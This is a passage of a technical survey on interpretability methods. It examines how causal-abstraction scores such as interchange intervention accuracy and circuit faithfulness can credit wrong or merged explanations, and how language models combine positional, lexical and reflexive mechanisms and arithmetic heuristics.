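### The same coincidence in the addition task

In the puzzle, the wrong model gives wrong answers on the excluded inputs, so checking its outputs on all four inputs would rule it out. The candidate models for addition all give the right sums, but a similar coincidence can still make a wrong one look correct.

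Suppose a network always adds Y and Z first, and a researcher tests the claim that it adds X and Y first, using the subspace that holds Y + Z. Swapping that subspace's value from a source input into a base input succeeds exactly when X − Z is the same in both inputs, because the two hypotheses make the same prediction only in that case. For example, with (4, 2, 4) as the base and (7, 5, 7) as the source, the network outputs 4 + 12 = 16 and the explanation predicts 12 + 4 = 16.

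The wrong explanation therefore fits the 100 inputs with X = Z perfectly. Comparing the subspace with an inactive one would not reveal the error, because the subspace is active and most swaps in the region change the output.

The problem is worse when an explanation can have several regions. Splitting the inputs by the value of X − Z gives 19 regions, from −9 to 9, and the wrong explanation has perfect IIA in each, so it reaches full coverage despite being wrong about every input. The only sign of the error is that 6.7 percent of all pairs have both inputs in the same region.

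The greedy algorithm of Pîslar and colleagues offers some protection. If "Y and Z first" is among the candidates and has a good alignment, the algorithm picks it first and assigns it all 1,000 inputs. If nobody proposed it, the algorithm can still assign 100 inputs to "X and Y first".

### What an unrestricted alignment can do

Even without a restriction on inputs, a wrong explanation can pass if the researcher has enough freedom in choosing the alignment. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) consider alignments that rewrite a layer's activity in new coordinates using any reversible function. DAS is the special case that allows only rotations.

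Their theorem says that if every reversible function is allowed, any algorithm for a task counts as an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as finite texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activity at any layer.
- At every layer, there is some activity that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order.
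- The network solves the task.

The theorem concerns swaps of the usual kind, whose values come from running real inputs or from earlier swaps.

In outline, it works because each input produces its own pattern of activity, so the alignment can identify the input and encode any information about it in the coordinates to be swapped. A swap then creates a combination of coordinates that no ordinary run produces, and the alignment can map this combination to whatever activity gives the predicted answer. For the base (4, 2, 8) and the source (3, 9, 7), one alignment could make the network output 20, as "X and Y first" predicts, and another could make it output 12, as "X and Z first" predicts. Much of the computation credited to the network would take place in the alignment. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting.

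A proof that such alignments exist doesn't show that anyone can find them, so they also tried to learn alignments from data. They compared groups of neurons, linear maps and reversible neural networks, which can represent much more complicated functions. In one task, a network with three layers of 16 units compared two pairs of objects, as described earlier. For the hypothesis that the network judges each pair separately, linear maps scored much lower at the third layer than at earlier layers. The reversible networks scored almost perfectly at every layer, so their results no longer indicated where the network stores the two judgements. Even on an untrained network with random weights, the most complex alignment exceeded 80 percent IIA, whereas guessing would score about 50 percent if the two answers were equally common.

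They repeated the test on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The prompts name two people, say that one of them gives the other something, and stop just before the recipient's name. In the proposed algorithm, a single variable records whether the giver is the person named first or second. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, yet the reversible networks reached 100 percent IIA on randomly initialised models of every size. These models don't meet the theorem's fifth condition, so the problem also occurs in practice in cases the proof doesn't cover.

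In the small network, however, IIA stayed at about 50 percent with every kind of alignment for the hypothesis that a variable stores the first object itself. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their reversible networks. IIA was also low when the language-model test used names that had not appeared in training. An ordinary test set with new combinations of familiar names had not revealed this problem.

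### Several explanations can pass at once

Restricting alignments to linear maps doesn't guarantee a unique explanation either. Suppose a layer stores X, Y and Z in three separate coordinates, and an output unit then adds all three at once. No step in this network adds just two of the numbers. But a researcher can still swap the component of the activity along the direction (1, 1, 0), which depends only on X + Y. For the base (4, 2, 8) and the source (3, 9, 7), the swap raises X + Y from 6 to 12 by adding 3 to each of the first two coordinates. The activity becomes (7, 5, 8) and the output is 20, as "X and Y first" predicts.

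The same construction works for Y + Z, X + Z, each number alone and the complete sum. All seven hypotheses have a perfect IIA on all million pairs, at the same layer of the same network. They are all true as claims about what can be controlled through a subspace. But if the three partial-sum hypotheses are read as claims about which addition comes first, they contradict one another and none is right.

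*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where the network represents each high-level variable. Constructive abstraction does require a location for each variable, but in the example each hypothesis meets this requirement in its own rotated coordinates, so the requirement doesn't rule any of them out.

Similar ambiguity appears in real networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that in networks small enough for researchers to list every candidate circuit, meaning every subset of components that might produce the behaviour, many incompatible circuits remain even after selection for both faithfulness and small size. Simplicity can't always decide between them. In one of the paper's examples, a symmetry of the model exchanges two minimal explanations, so any preference that respects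 the symmetry must rank them equally. The same is true of "X and Y first" and "Y and Z first" in the three-coordinate network, because exchanging X and Z turns one into the other. The paper concludes that anyone who claims to have found the algorithm a network really uses needs evidence that singles it out.

### Metrics tested on systems with known answers

Researchers who study a trained network usually don't know the right explanation, so they can't tell whether a high score is deserved. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) therefore assembled ten systems whose correct high-level explanation is known, including a simulated gas, a predator-prey model, a gene network, a microprocessor and a transformer compiled from a known program. For each system, they also made wrong explanations by altering the model, the translation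 or the conditions under which it should hold. They then tested whether each of more than thirty metrics distinguished the right explanations from the wrong ones.

Metrics based on outputs, sensitivity to inputs or the information in internal states were unreliable. Causal metrics did best, but they differed in what they missed. The best performer was a new one, the causal abstraction error or CAE. In the notation used earlier for exact abstraction, it is the average

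$$\mathrm{CAE}=\mathbb{E}_{b,i}\Big[D\big(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}(\delta(b)),\ \tau(\mathcal{L}_i(b))\big)\Big],$$

where $D$ measures the distance between the predicted and the actual values of chosen high-level variables. The interventions $i$ include changes to parts of the system that the explanation ignores. The explanation implies that these changes have no effect, so any effect counts as an error.

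Six small experiments tested specific mistakes:

| Mistake in the explanation | IIA | CAE without changes to ignored parts | CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out a resource that affects the final number of prey | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Leaves out a backup route to the output | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Has a wrong intermediate value that a later step corrects | Missed | Detected | Detected |
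| Says an intermediate variable affects the output when it doesn't | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Has a wrong rule for a value that no real input produces | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Says an intermediate variable doesn't affect the output when it does | Missed | Detected | Detected |

The third mistake shows a limit of comparing only outputs. The system doubles $x$ and adds 3, while the explanation triples $x$, multiplies by two thirds and adds 3. After any swap, both give $2x_s + 3$, where $x_s$ is the value of $x$ in the source input, so IIA is perfect although the explanation's intermediate value is wrong.

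The IIA results for the fifth and sixth mistakes are odd. A standard swap uses only values that real inputs produce, so it should miss the fifth mistake. It should catch the sixth, because the swap changes the output when the explanation predicts no change. The study's version of IIA may choose its interventions differently, so these two results are weak evidence about standard swaps.

The study also measured how many interventions it takes to detect a rare error. In a transformer that ranks the numbers in a list, one wrong explanation fails only when the first number is the smallest. For a list of length $\ell$, this happens with probability $1/\ell$, and detecting the error with 95 percent power takes about $2.5\ell$ interventions. More generally, the number of tests needed to detect an error that appears with probability $p$ is proportional to $1/p$. Inside the region X = Z, the wrong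 explanation of addition never fails, so $p$ is zero and no number of tests there can detect the error.

CAE doesn't resolve this problem. Only two of the ten systems, the gene network and a logic circuit, contain parts that the correct explanation ignores, and none of the ten is a trained neural network. CAE also needs an explicit translation from internal states to high-level values, which DAS doesn't provide. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that CAE evaluates whatever translation the researcher supplies, so a contrived one can still pass.

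### How defenders of causal abstraction reply

The usual reply to the triviality theorem is to restrict the alignment. Sutter and colleagues themselves suggest linear maps when there is reason to think the network stores the relevant variables linearly. In their experiment on the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the score of linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's ability. They were inclined to see this as support for linear storage but could not justify the inference formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy.

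The GPT-2 addition experiment is better evidence that restricting alignments to linear ones matters, because linear alignments could not make the partial sums fit perfectly in the middle layers. But the restriction is weaker when there are few inputs, as in the logic task. If none of that task's 64 activity patterns is a linear combination of the others, a linear function can assign any values to the inputs, which makes it easy to find a subspace that contains a proposed variable. The later layers must still respond to a swap as predicted, which constrains the alignment.

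Geiger and colleagues, in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem but draw a different conclusion. If any reversible translation is allowed, they are willing to say that every suitable network implements every algorithm for its task, because the translation would let someone control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every such true claim explains much, because a good explanation must also predict what the system will do in new cases.

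Their example is a child who can tell whether two shapes match, whether two faces match, and whether the answers to those questions are the same. If the child does this by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, the same procedure should work with arrows in place of faces, provided the child can tell up from down. If the child fails with arrows, the explanation described a narrower ability than it seemed to. A contrived alignment would usually fail this kind of test, since nothing connects it to how the system handles unfamiliar inputs. Linear maps are somewhat justified here because later parts of a system can easily read linearly stored information.

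This reply fits the failure on new names well. Geiger and colleagues are less convincing when they stress how difficult the required alignments were to learn. The alignment was difficult to learn for the hypothesis about storing the first object, but Sutter and colleagues learned nearly perfect alignments for other hypotheses.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks share an explanation without having to identify it. They make variants of each network by altering components that don't matter for the task, then check whether internal activity is more alike among one network's variants than between the networks. If it isn't, the networks probably work the same way. On the task of naming the recipient, their similarity score, from 0 to 1, averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within two families of language models and 0.13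 between them. Earlier studies had found different circuits in the two families.

Sun and Toneva also compared one network's activity on two different tasks, and a researcher could compare two regions of a piecewise model in the same way. A high similarity score would count against giving the regions different explanations, but a low score would be harder to interpret, because different inputs can produce different activity even when the network follows the same procedure.

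### Which objections weigh more on a piecewise model

The puzzle about restricted inputs is more serious for a piecewise model because the algorithm chooses inputs on which the explanation succeeds. In the LessWrong example, someone had to specify that only (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur. A greedy search over all four inputs with a threshold of 1 would select those two, since they are the only pair for which swaps succeed in both directions. Such a coincidence can't help a single explanation that is tested on every input.

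If two explanations pass in each of three regions, they can be combined into 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 piecewise models with the same regions and equally good scores. The greedy algorithm keeps only one explanation per region, so its output doesn't show the alternatives. A researcher should record every explanation that passes in a region and count the swaps there on which their predictions differ. In the region X = Z, the count is zero for "X and Y first" and "Y and Z first" because they make the same prediction on every swap.

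Freedom in fitting the alignment causes about equally serious problems for both kinds of model if each explanation has one alignment trained on all inputs, as in the experiments of Pîslar and colleagues. These problems would be much worse if researchers trained a new alignment for each region. In the logic task, a region of 16 inputs allows only 240 swaps between different inputs, far too few to determine a 256-dimensional subspace.

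Geiger and colleagues rely most on tests on new inputs, but a piecewise model makes these tests easier to evade. If a single explanation fails on a new input, the failure counts against it. With several regions, a researcher can say that the input belonged in another region, and with enough regions, one will usually fit. Researchers therefore have to fix the rule that assigns inputs to regions before they run the new swaps, and should count moving an input afterwards as a failure.

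## When several mechanisms act on the same input

A piecewise model is a hard switch. In the definition of Pîslar and colleagues, each input activates the variables of one explanation and sets all the others to null. But a network may also run several mechanisms on the same input and add up their effects, as a weighted mixture. An explanation can then fail on a swap because another mechanism outweighed the one it describes, even though both were active. (This is a different sense of the word from the mixtures of causal models described earlier.)

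The clearest case comes from Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who studied how language models answer questions about a list of paired items.

### Three ways to find an item in a list

A typical prompt is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe three mechanisms that would find the answer, each written as a causal model with one intermediate variable:

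- The positional mechanism stores the place in the list of the pair that the question is about. It then retrieves the answer from the pair in that place.
- The lexical mechanism stores the word in the question, here "Tim", and retrieves the item paired with that word.
- The reflexive mechanism stores a pointer to the answer itself and retrieves that item, provided it occurs in the prompt.

The reflexive mechanism makes sense because these models process text from left to right, even though needing a pointer to the answer in order to find the answer seems circular. In "Tim loves tea", the activity at "Tim" can't include information about tea, which comes later, so the model can't answer "Who loves tea?" by searching for a name marked with "tea". But the activity at "tea" can include information about Tim. The model can therefore store a pointer to Tim there while processing the list, and retrieve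 it when the question mentions tea.

All three mechanisms give the correct answer on every ordinary prompt, so only interventions can distinguish them. Let the prompt above be the base, and let the source be "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" One swap then leads to three predictions:

| Mechanism | Variable in the base | Variable in the source | Predicted answer after the swap |
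|---|---|---|---|
| Positional | fourth pair | second pair | jam |
| Lexical | Tim | Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | pointer to "tea" | pointer to "pie" | pie |

If the swap had no effect, the answer would still be "tea". The swap replaces all the activity at the last token of one layer, so it moves all three variables at once.

An answer of "pie" is ambiguous because it is also the source's answer. The network might have retrieved it already, in which case the swap would move a finished answer instead of a pointer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed the source so that Ann loves cod, which the base doesn't mention. After a swap at the layer they had chosen, Gemma-2-2B did not answer "cod", so the activity there held a pointer with no target in the base. After a swap one layer later, it did answer "cod", so the network does not simply avoid words that are missing from the prompt.

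### The mixture formula

With lists of 20 groups, the positional mechanism decides nearly every answer when it points to the first or last group, but only about 20 percent of answers when it points to the middle. Many of the other answers come from groups close to the one it points to. The remaining influence comes mainly from the reflexive mechanism when the question asks for the first item in a group, and mainly from the lexical mechanism when it asks for the last. Both contribute when it asks for an item in between.

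To predict these answers, Gur-Arieh and colleagues give each group $i$ a score. Let $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ be the groups in the base that the positional, lexical and reflexive variables point to after the swap. In the example with four pairs, these are 2, 1 and 3. The score is

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}.$$

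The positional term is a bell curve centred on $i_P$, so neighbouring groups also receive some of its score. For a list of $n$ groups, its width is $\sigma(i_P)=\alpha(i_P/n)^2+\beta(i_P/n)+\gamma$, which allows the curve to be narrow at the ends of the list and wide in the middle. The lexical term adds a score only to group $i_L$, and the reflexive term only to group $i_R$, each with a weight that depends on that group's position in the list. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

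With invented weights, the four-pair example works out as follows:

| Answer | Positional | Lexical | Reflexive | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ale | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 48.4% |
| jam | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 29.3% |
| pie | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 17.8% |
| tea | 0.125 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 4.5% |

The positional term alone would make "jam" the most likely answer, but adding the lexical term makes "ale" the most likely. If the lexical variable pointed to the fourth pair with the same weight, "jam" would be the most likely answer at 37.6 percent, and "tea" would have 25.8 percent. The lexical term overrides the positional term only when it points to a neighbour of the group with the highest positional score.

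### Fitting and testing the mixture

Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted the formula to Gemma-2-2B on a task about musicians, genres and instruments, with 20 groups of three items. There are $20^3 = 8{,}000$ combinations of $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$. For each combination, they ran 150 swaps (1.2 million in all) and averaged the network's probabilities. They learned the weights from 70 percent of the 8,000 averaged distributions and used 15 percent for validation and 15 percent for testing.

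Their measure is Jensen–Shannon similarity. For a predicted distribution $p$ and the network's distribution $q$, with $m$ as their average, it is

$$\mathrm{JSS}(p,q) = 1-\tfrac12\sum_i p_i\log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i}-\tfrac12\sum_i q_i\log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}.$$

It is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that never favour the same item. The results depend on which of the three items in a group the question asks for:

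| Model | First item | Second item | Third item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Mixture with the network's actual positional scores | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Mixture with position confined to one group | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Without the positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without the lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
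| Positional bell curve only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| All probability on the positional answer | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

On average, the mixture scores 0.95. Position alone, in the form earlier research had assumed, scores 0.44, which is worse than the 0.50 for a uniform guess. But this score penalizes putting all the probability on one item. A model that does so scores 0.44 if the network gives that item a probability of about 24 percent, whereas a uniform guess always overlaps somewhat with the network's distribution.

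Replacing certainty with a bell curve raises the average for position alone to 0.76. Much of the improvement from 0.44 to 0.95 can therefore come from describing the positional signal as blurred. Adding the other two mechanisms to the bell curve raises the average further, from 0.76 to 0.95.

The mixture also has more freedom to fit the data, with 44 parameters: one positional weight, 20 lexical weights, 20 reflexive weights and three numbers for the width. The bell curve alone has four, and the version that puts all its probability on one item has none. Overfitting is unlikely with 5,600 distributions to learn from, and the test uses new combinations of the three indices. But each index value also occurs in training, so the test shows mainly that the three effects combine as the formula predicts. It doesn't show that the weights carry over to a longer list, and the formula has no lexical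 weight for a 21st group.

### Whether the mechanisms really act together

IIA compares the answers on each swap, while this similarity compares probabilities averaged over 150 swaps, so a similarity of 0.95 does not mean that the formula predicts 95 percent of swaps. Suppose the network answers "ale" with certainty in half of the swaps and "jam" with certainty in the other half. A formula that gives each answer a probability of 50 percent has a similarity of 1, but a model that must predict the same answer for all of these swaps has an IIA of at most 50 percent.

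The same example shows that the averages can't distinguish a mixture from a switch. The network could use one mechanism per swap, chosen by something other than the three indices, such as the particular names in the prompt, and the averaged probabilities would still look like a mixture.

Two further experiments make a pure switch unlikely. In one, Gur-Arieh and colleagues arranged the swaps so that the positional mechanism and the stronger of the other two pointed to the same item. Gemma-2-2B then consistently answered with that item, even when it was in the middle of the list. A switch that sometimes selected the blurred positional signal would still produce answers from neighbouring groups. If the two signals add up, these answers should disappear, because the second signal determines which nearby group the answer comes from.

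In the other experiment, they changed the source so that the lexical or reflexive variable pointed to a word missing from the base, for example by asking about Max instead of Ann. The network used position instead, and its answers were scattered around the group that the positional variable pointed to. The positional information was therefore present even on inputs where another mechanism normally decides the answer. A piecewise model that assigned those inputs to the lexical mechanism would set the positional variable to null and predict that it has no effect.

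### Why regions can't express the interaction

The mechanisms also change each other's influence, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues call competitive synergy. When the lexical and positional variables point to nearby groups, the lexical signal strengthens and the positional signal weakens. When they point to distant groups, neither affects the other. The lexical signal also weakens when the lexical variable points to a group near the reflexive variable's.

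No partition of the inputs can reproduce this. For example, two sources can both have a question about Ann, with Ann in the second pair of the first source and the fourth pair of the other. Both give the lexical variable the value "Ann", so the lexical mechanism predicts "ale" for both. But the positional mechanism points to the second pair with the first source and the fourth pair with the other, and only the second pair is next to Ann's pair in the four-pair base. The network should therefore favour "ale" more strongly with the first source.

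Suppose a piecewise model assigns the base to the lexical mechanism. If both sources are in the same region, the model predicts the same answer for both and misses the difference. If one source is in another region, the swap crosses a boundary, where the model has no agreed prediction. Smaller regions don't help, because regions can only sort inputs one at a time, and the distance between the two groups depends on both the base and the source.

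The mixture avoids this problem because it is a single causal model for all inputs, with three intermediate variables and an output mechanism that weighs them. It resembles the refined models in the logic task more than a piecewise model, although Gur-Arieh and colleagues present it as an application of Pîslar and colleagues' approach. A switch is the limiting case of the mixture, in which one term dominates all the others. Position comes close to dominating at the ends of the list, where Li and colleagues found their well-explained region.

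The formula reproduces the boost for neighbouring groups, because their scores add up, but it has no term for one signal reducing another's score. The softmax does lower a group's probability when another group's score rises. The missing interactions may partly explain why the similarity stays at 0.96 to 0.98 even with the network's actual positional scores.

### How general the pattern is

The main pattern held in all nine models that Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested, which came from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families and had 2 to 72 billion parameters. They ran two tasks on all nine models and all ten tasks on only two of the models, which covers 34 of the 90 combinations of model and task. They report fits of the formula for two models on two tasks each, with similarities between 0.92 and 0.96. The evidence that several mechanisms contribute is therefore broader than the evidence for this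 formula.

The researchers also checked whether the positional mechanism weakens in longer lists only because the text is longer. They padded shorter lists with filler to match the length of a 20-group list. The pattern for each list size changed little, so the number of groups matters more than the length of the text.

Very long filler, with up to 500 tokens between groups or about 10,000 in total, did reduce the lexical mechanism's influence in Gemma-2-2B, while the positional mechanism and answers close to its group gained slightly. The positional signal also became more blurred, and in the first half of the list it almost vanished except at the first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts. They tracked which mechanism the answers followed but didn't report the formula's similarity, so the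 experiment doesn't show that weights learned on short prompts still work on long ones.

The balance also depends on how a network represents word order. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, tested 22 models on 29 versions of the same tasks. Rotary position encoding is the standard way to give a network information about word order. In all 13 models that apply it in every layer, the positional mechanism determined more answers than either the lexical or the reflexive mechanism. The other nine are newer designs that vary the encoding between layers, and in each of them the lexical or the reflexive mechanism determined the most answers. Among answers that matched one of the three mechanisms, the positional share ranged from 65 percent in Qwen2.5-72B to 22 percent in Gemma-4 2B.

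These models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared three small models trained the same way. Limiting half of the layers to nearby words did not reduce the role of position. Doing this and also removing the position encoding from the other layers, which can use the whole text, cut the ratio of positional answers to lexical and reflexive ones from 0.30 to 0.14. Answers that matched no mechanism also became rarer, so the positional signal had not just become more blurred.

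The altered model was much better than the standard one at retrieving several values at once (81 percent against 35), but worse at choosing one of four similar labels. When the labels shared two of their four words, it was right 57 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for the standard model. A list of each network's mechanisms would not reveal this difference, because all three models use the same mechanisms in different proportions.

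### Arithmetic with a bag of heuristics

The list task has three mechanisms, but a network may combine far more. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studies how language models solve problems such as "226 − 68 =" without special training in arithmetic. In Llama3-8B, the main model studied, the answer becomes readable at the last token from layer 16 onwards, and about 200 neurons in each of these layers, or 1.5 percent, are enough to reproduce most of the model's behaviour for a given operation.

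Most of these neurons follow a simple rule, which the researchers call a heuristic. A neuron may respond when

- one of the numbers or the result lies in a certain range, such as 150 to 180;
- one of them leaves a certain remainder, for example when divided by 5;
- one of them has a certain pattern of digits, such as a final 8;
- the two numbers are equal;
- the result of a division belongs to a small set of values.

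Some neurons raise the scores of matching answers directly. Others respond to only one of the two numbers and often supply information for later layers.

The contributions add up because the layer's output is a sum of fixed vectors, one per neuron, each multiplied by that neuron's activation. Suppose the input is 226 − 68, and one rule favours results from 150 to 180, another favours results that end in 8, and a third favours results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two rules leave 158, 168 and 178, and only 158 also satisfies the third, so it gets the largest total even though none of the rules computes the subtraction.

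Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 percent of the most important neurons to at least one type of heuristic. Their criterion is fairly loose, since a neuron counts as a match if 60 percent of its top-activating prompts fit the heuristic. They also defined the types after looking at the neurons.

Nikankin and colleagues tested the heuristics causally by ablating neurons, which here means setting them to zero. Ablating all neurons of one heuristic type lowered accuracy on the prompts it applies to by 29 points on average, from 95 percent, and lowered accuracy on other prompts by less. If each prompt depended on one heuristic, and the neurons covered every prompt they should, nearly all answers to the matching prompts would have been wrong. They attribute the remaining accuracy partly to gaps in the neurons' coverage and partly to other heuristics that still support the answer.

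They then removed neurons chosen separately for each prompt, from all the heuristics that apply to it. This did far more damage than removing the same number of neurons from heuristics that don't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they tested. The damage also seems fairly specific to arithmetic. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) describes earlier work in which removing arithmetic neurons left many other abilities comparatively unaffected.

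The model's mistakes are also more consistent with adding the heuristics' effects together than with switching between heuristics. In a sample of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, the incorrect ones had more matching heuristic neurons on average, but these neurons gave the right answer slightly less total support. The number of matching neurons therefore matters less than how strongly they favour the right answer.

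A piecewise model would describe such a network badly, because one problem falls under many rules at once. The intermediate scores in GPT-2 small's addition task might also arise because the network combines many partial cues. "X and Y first" could then predict some swaps correctly even if there is no region in which the network computes X + Y. This is only a possibility, since the two cases differ greatly and Pîslar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on a small set of sums with three numbers.

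### Scoring a mixture with IIA

A mixture can have an IIA if its weighted sum gives a definite answer. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked models questions like "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" Comparing only the numbers gives 110 cm, while comparing only the units gives 1.2 m. In base-10 logarithms, the numbers differ by 1.96 and the units by −2. The sum is −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly larger.

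The researchers predicted how strongly Qwen3-4B preferred one answer when comparing metric lengths. On close comparisons held out from fitting, the exact sum explained only 2 percent of the variation in this preference, while knowing which number was larger and which unit was larger explained 76 percent. The model therefore seems to rely on these two coarse cues, which work well unless they conflict and nearly cancel out.

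Sasaki and colleagues then used DAS to find one subspace for the difference in numbers and another for the difference in units. In each test, they took each value from a different source and swapped both into the base. The swap should change the answer in half of the tests, so a subspace with no effect on the answer scores about 50 percent. At every layer they report, this pair of variables had a higher IIA than three alternatives, including one in which the network first converts both quantities to a common scale.

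However, the high-level model in this test adds the two exact differences, so it always gives the correct answer. The model's high IIA supports the claim that the network handles numbers and units separately before combining them. The evidence that the network combines them as coarse cues comes only from the predictions of its preferences.

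## One circuit for a task or several for its subsets

Researchers who study circuits, the subsets of a network's components and connections that produce a behaviour, face the same choice between one explanation and several. They usually collect examples of a task, find one circuit for all of them and interpret it as the network's way of doing the task. If the network handles some examples differently from others, the circuit may combine two mechanisms, and its score may not show this.

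### What circuit faithfulness measures

Circuit researchers treat the network as a graph. The nodes are attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token separately. An edge means that one component reads another's output. To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it, often by substituting activity from a different prompt, and check how much of the behaviour remains. Rai and colleagues define the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ as

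$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(G)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $G$ is the full network and $\varnothing$ is the network with everything ablated. The quantity $m$ is the lead of the right answer over a wrong one in the network's output scores, averaged over prompts. If the lead is 5 in the full network, −1 with everything ablated and 4 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is (4 + 1)/(5 + 1) = 0.83. It can exceed 1 if the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full network does, and it can fall below 0.

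This test keeps one part of the network intact and replaces the rest, whereas an interchange intervention replaces only one part. IIA also needs a high-level model to predict the result of each swap. Circuit faithfulness doesn't need one, so it shows where a computation happens but not what its steps are. Because faithfulness compares averages, errors can cancel out. A circuit with a lead of 9 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half also has a faithfulness of 0.83, although it gets half the answers wrong.

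The full network always has a faithfulness score of 1 but, like the trivial model, explains nothing, so researchers limit the size of a circuit. Rai and colleagues mostly report circuits with 5 percent of the network's edges.

### A merged circuit can score as well as separate ones

Attribution-based methods find a circuit by estimating how much ablating each edge would change the network's output on each example. They average these attribution scores over the data set and keep the edges with the highest averages. This procedure doesn't check whether all the examples rely on the same edges.

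To see what happens when they don't, Rai and colleagues mixed two tasks in equal parts. One was arithmetic, such as "10 + 50 =". The other was entity binding, which resembles the list task described earlier: the prompt states which box each object is in, and the model has to name the object in one of the boxes. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the circuits had these scores:

| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on entity binding |
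|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The two separate circuits and the merged circuit all have the same number of edges. Each separate circuit fails on the other's task, but the merged circuit does at least as well on both tasks as each separate circuit does on its own. Of the merged circuit's edges, 28 percent are in both separate circuits, 15 percent only in the arithmetic circuit, 55 percent only in the entity-binding circuit and 2 percent in neither. It therefore keeps 43 percent of the arithmetic circuit's edges. The arithmetic score stayed at 0.92, so the other 57 percent were either unnecessary or replaceable.

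The result mostly holds for other tasks and models. In ten combinations of a model and a pair of tasks, no merged circuit scored below 0.46 on either task, while circuits found for one task scored below 0.30 on the other in 13 of 20 tests. But merging sometimes hurts performance. When Rai and colleagues estimated attribution with a cruder method, the merged circuit for arithmetic and entity binding scored 0.71 on one task and 0.08 on the other.

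Combining high-level models can raise IIA because a single model makes wrong predictions on the inputs it doesn't fit. A circuit doesn't specify the steps of a computation, so it can include the edges for two mechanisms without contradiction. One merged circuit can therefore be as faithful as several separate ones, and the reason to separate them has to be what we can learn from each. Someone might try to interpret the merged circuit above as a single algorithm, but there probably isn't one.

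### Transfer between versions of one task

Rai and colleagues then looked for different mechanisms within a single task. They made 32 versions of four tasks by changing the wording, the number of items or the kind of names. One task was to name the recipient in a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Another was sequence completion, where the model continues a sequence from earlier in the prompt. They found a circuit for each version and tested it on related versions. A transfer fails if the circuit scores lower than the target version's own circuit by more than a noise margin.

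| Task | Transfer in both directions | In one direction | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the recipient | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All 136 pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding supplies 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mainly describe that task.

If circuits transfer in only one direction between two versions of a task, one version might require everything the other does and something more. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, the circuit for questions about the first of eight boxes scores only 0.27 on questions about the last box, while the last box's own circuit scores 0.93 on them. The last box's circuit shows no such drop on questions about the first.

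But a one-way transfer can also mean that one of the circuits is poor. In the same model, the circuit for lists of three boxes fails to transfer to lists of five, where it scores 0.47 and the circuit for lists of five scores 0.98. It scores only 0.41 on the lists of three it came from, so the failure isn't evidence that the model uses a different mechanism for longer lists. This circuit accounts for six of the 86 one-way pairs.

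The seven pairs that fail in both directions are better evidence. Three of them compare ordinary names with labels such as "Person X" in the recipient task, one in each model tested. Another three compare the last box in a list with an earlier one. The failures vary a lot in size. Between the first and last boxes in Llama, the shortfalls are 39 and 18 percentage points, but for one pair in Qwen the smaller shortfall is 5.9 points, just above the 5.3-point margin. The margin accounts only for the choice of test prompts, not for how much a circuit changes when researchers find it from different examples of the same version.

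### Grouping examples by attribution

In these tests, the researchers knew which version each example came from. They also tried to find the groups without labels:

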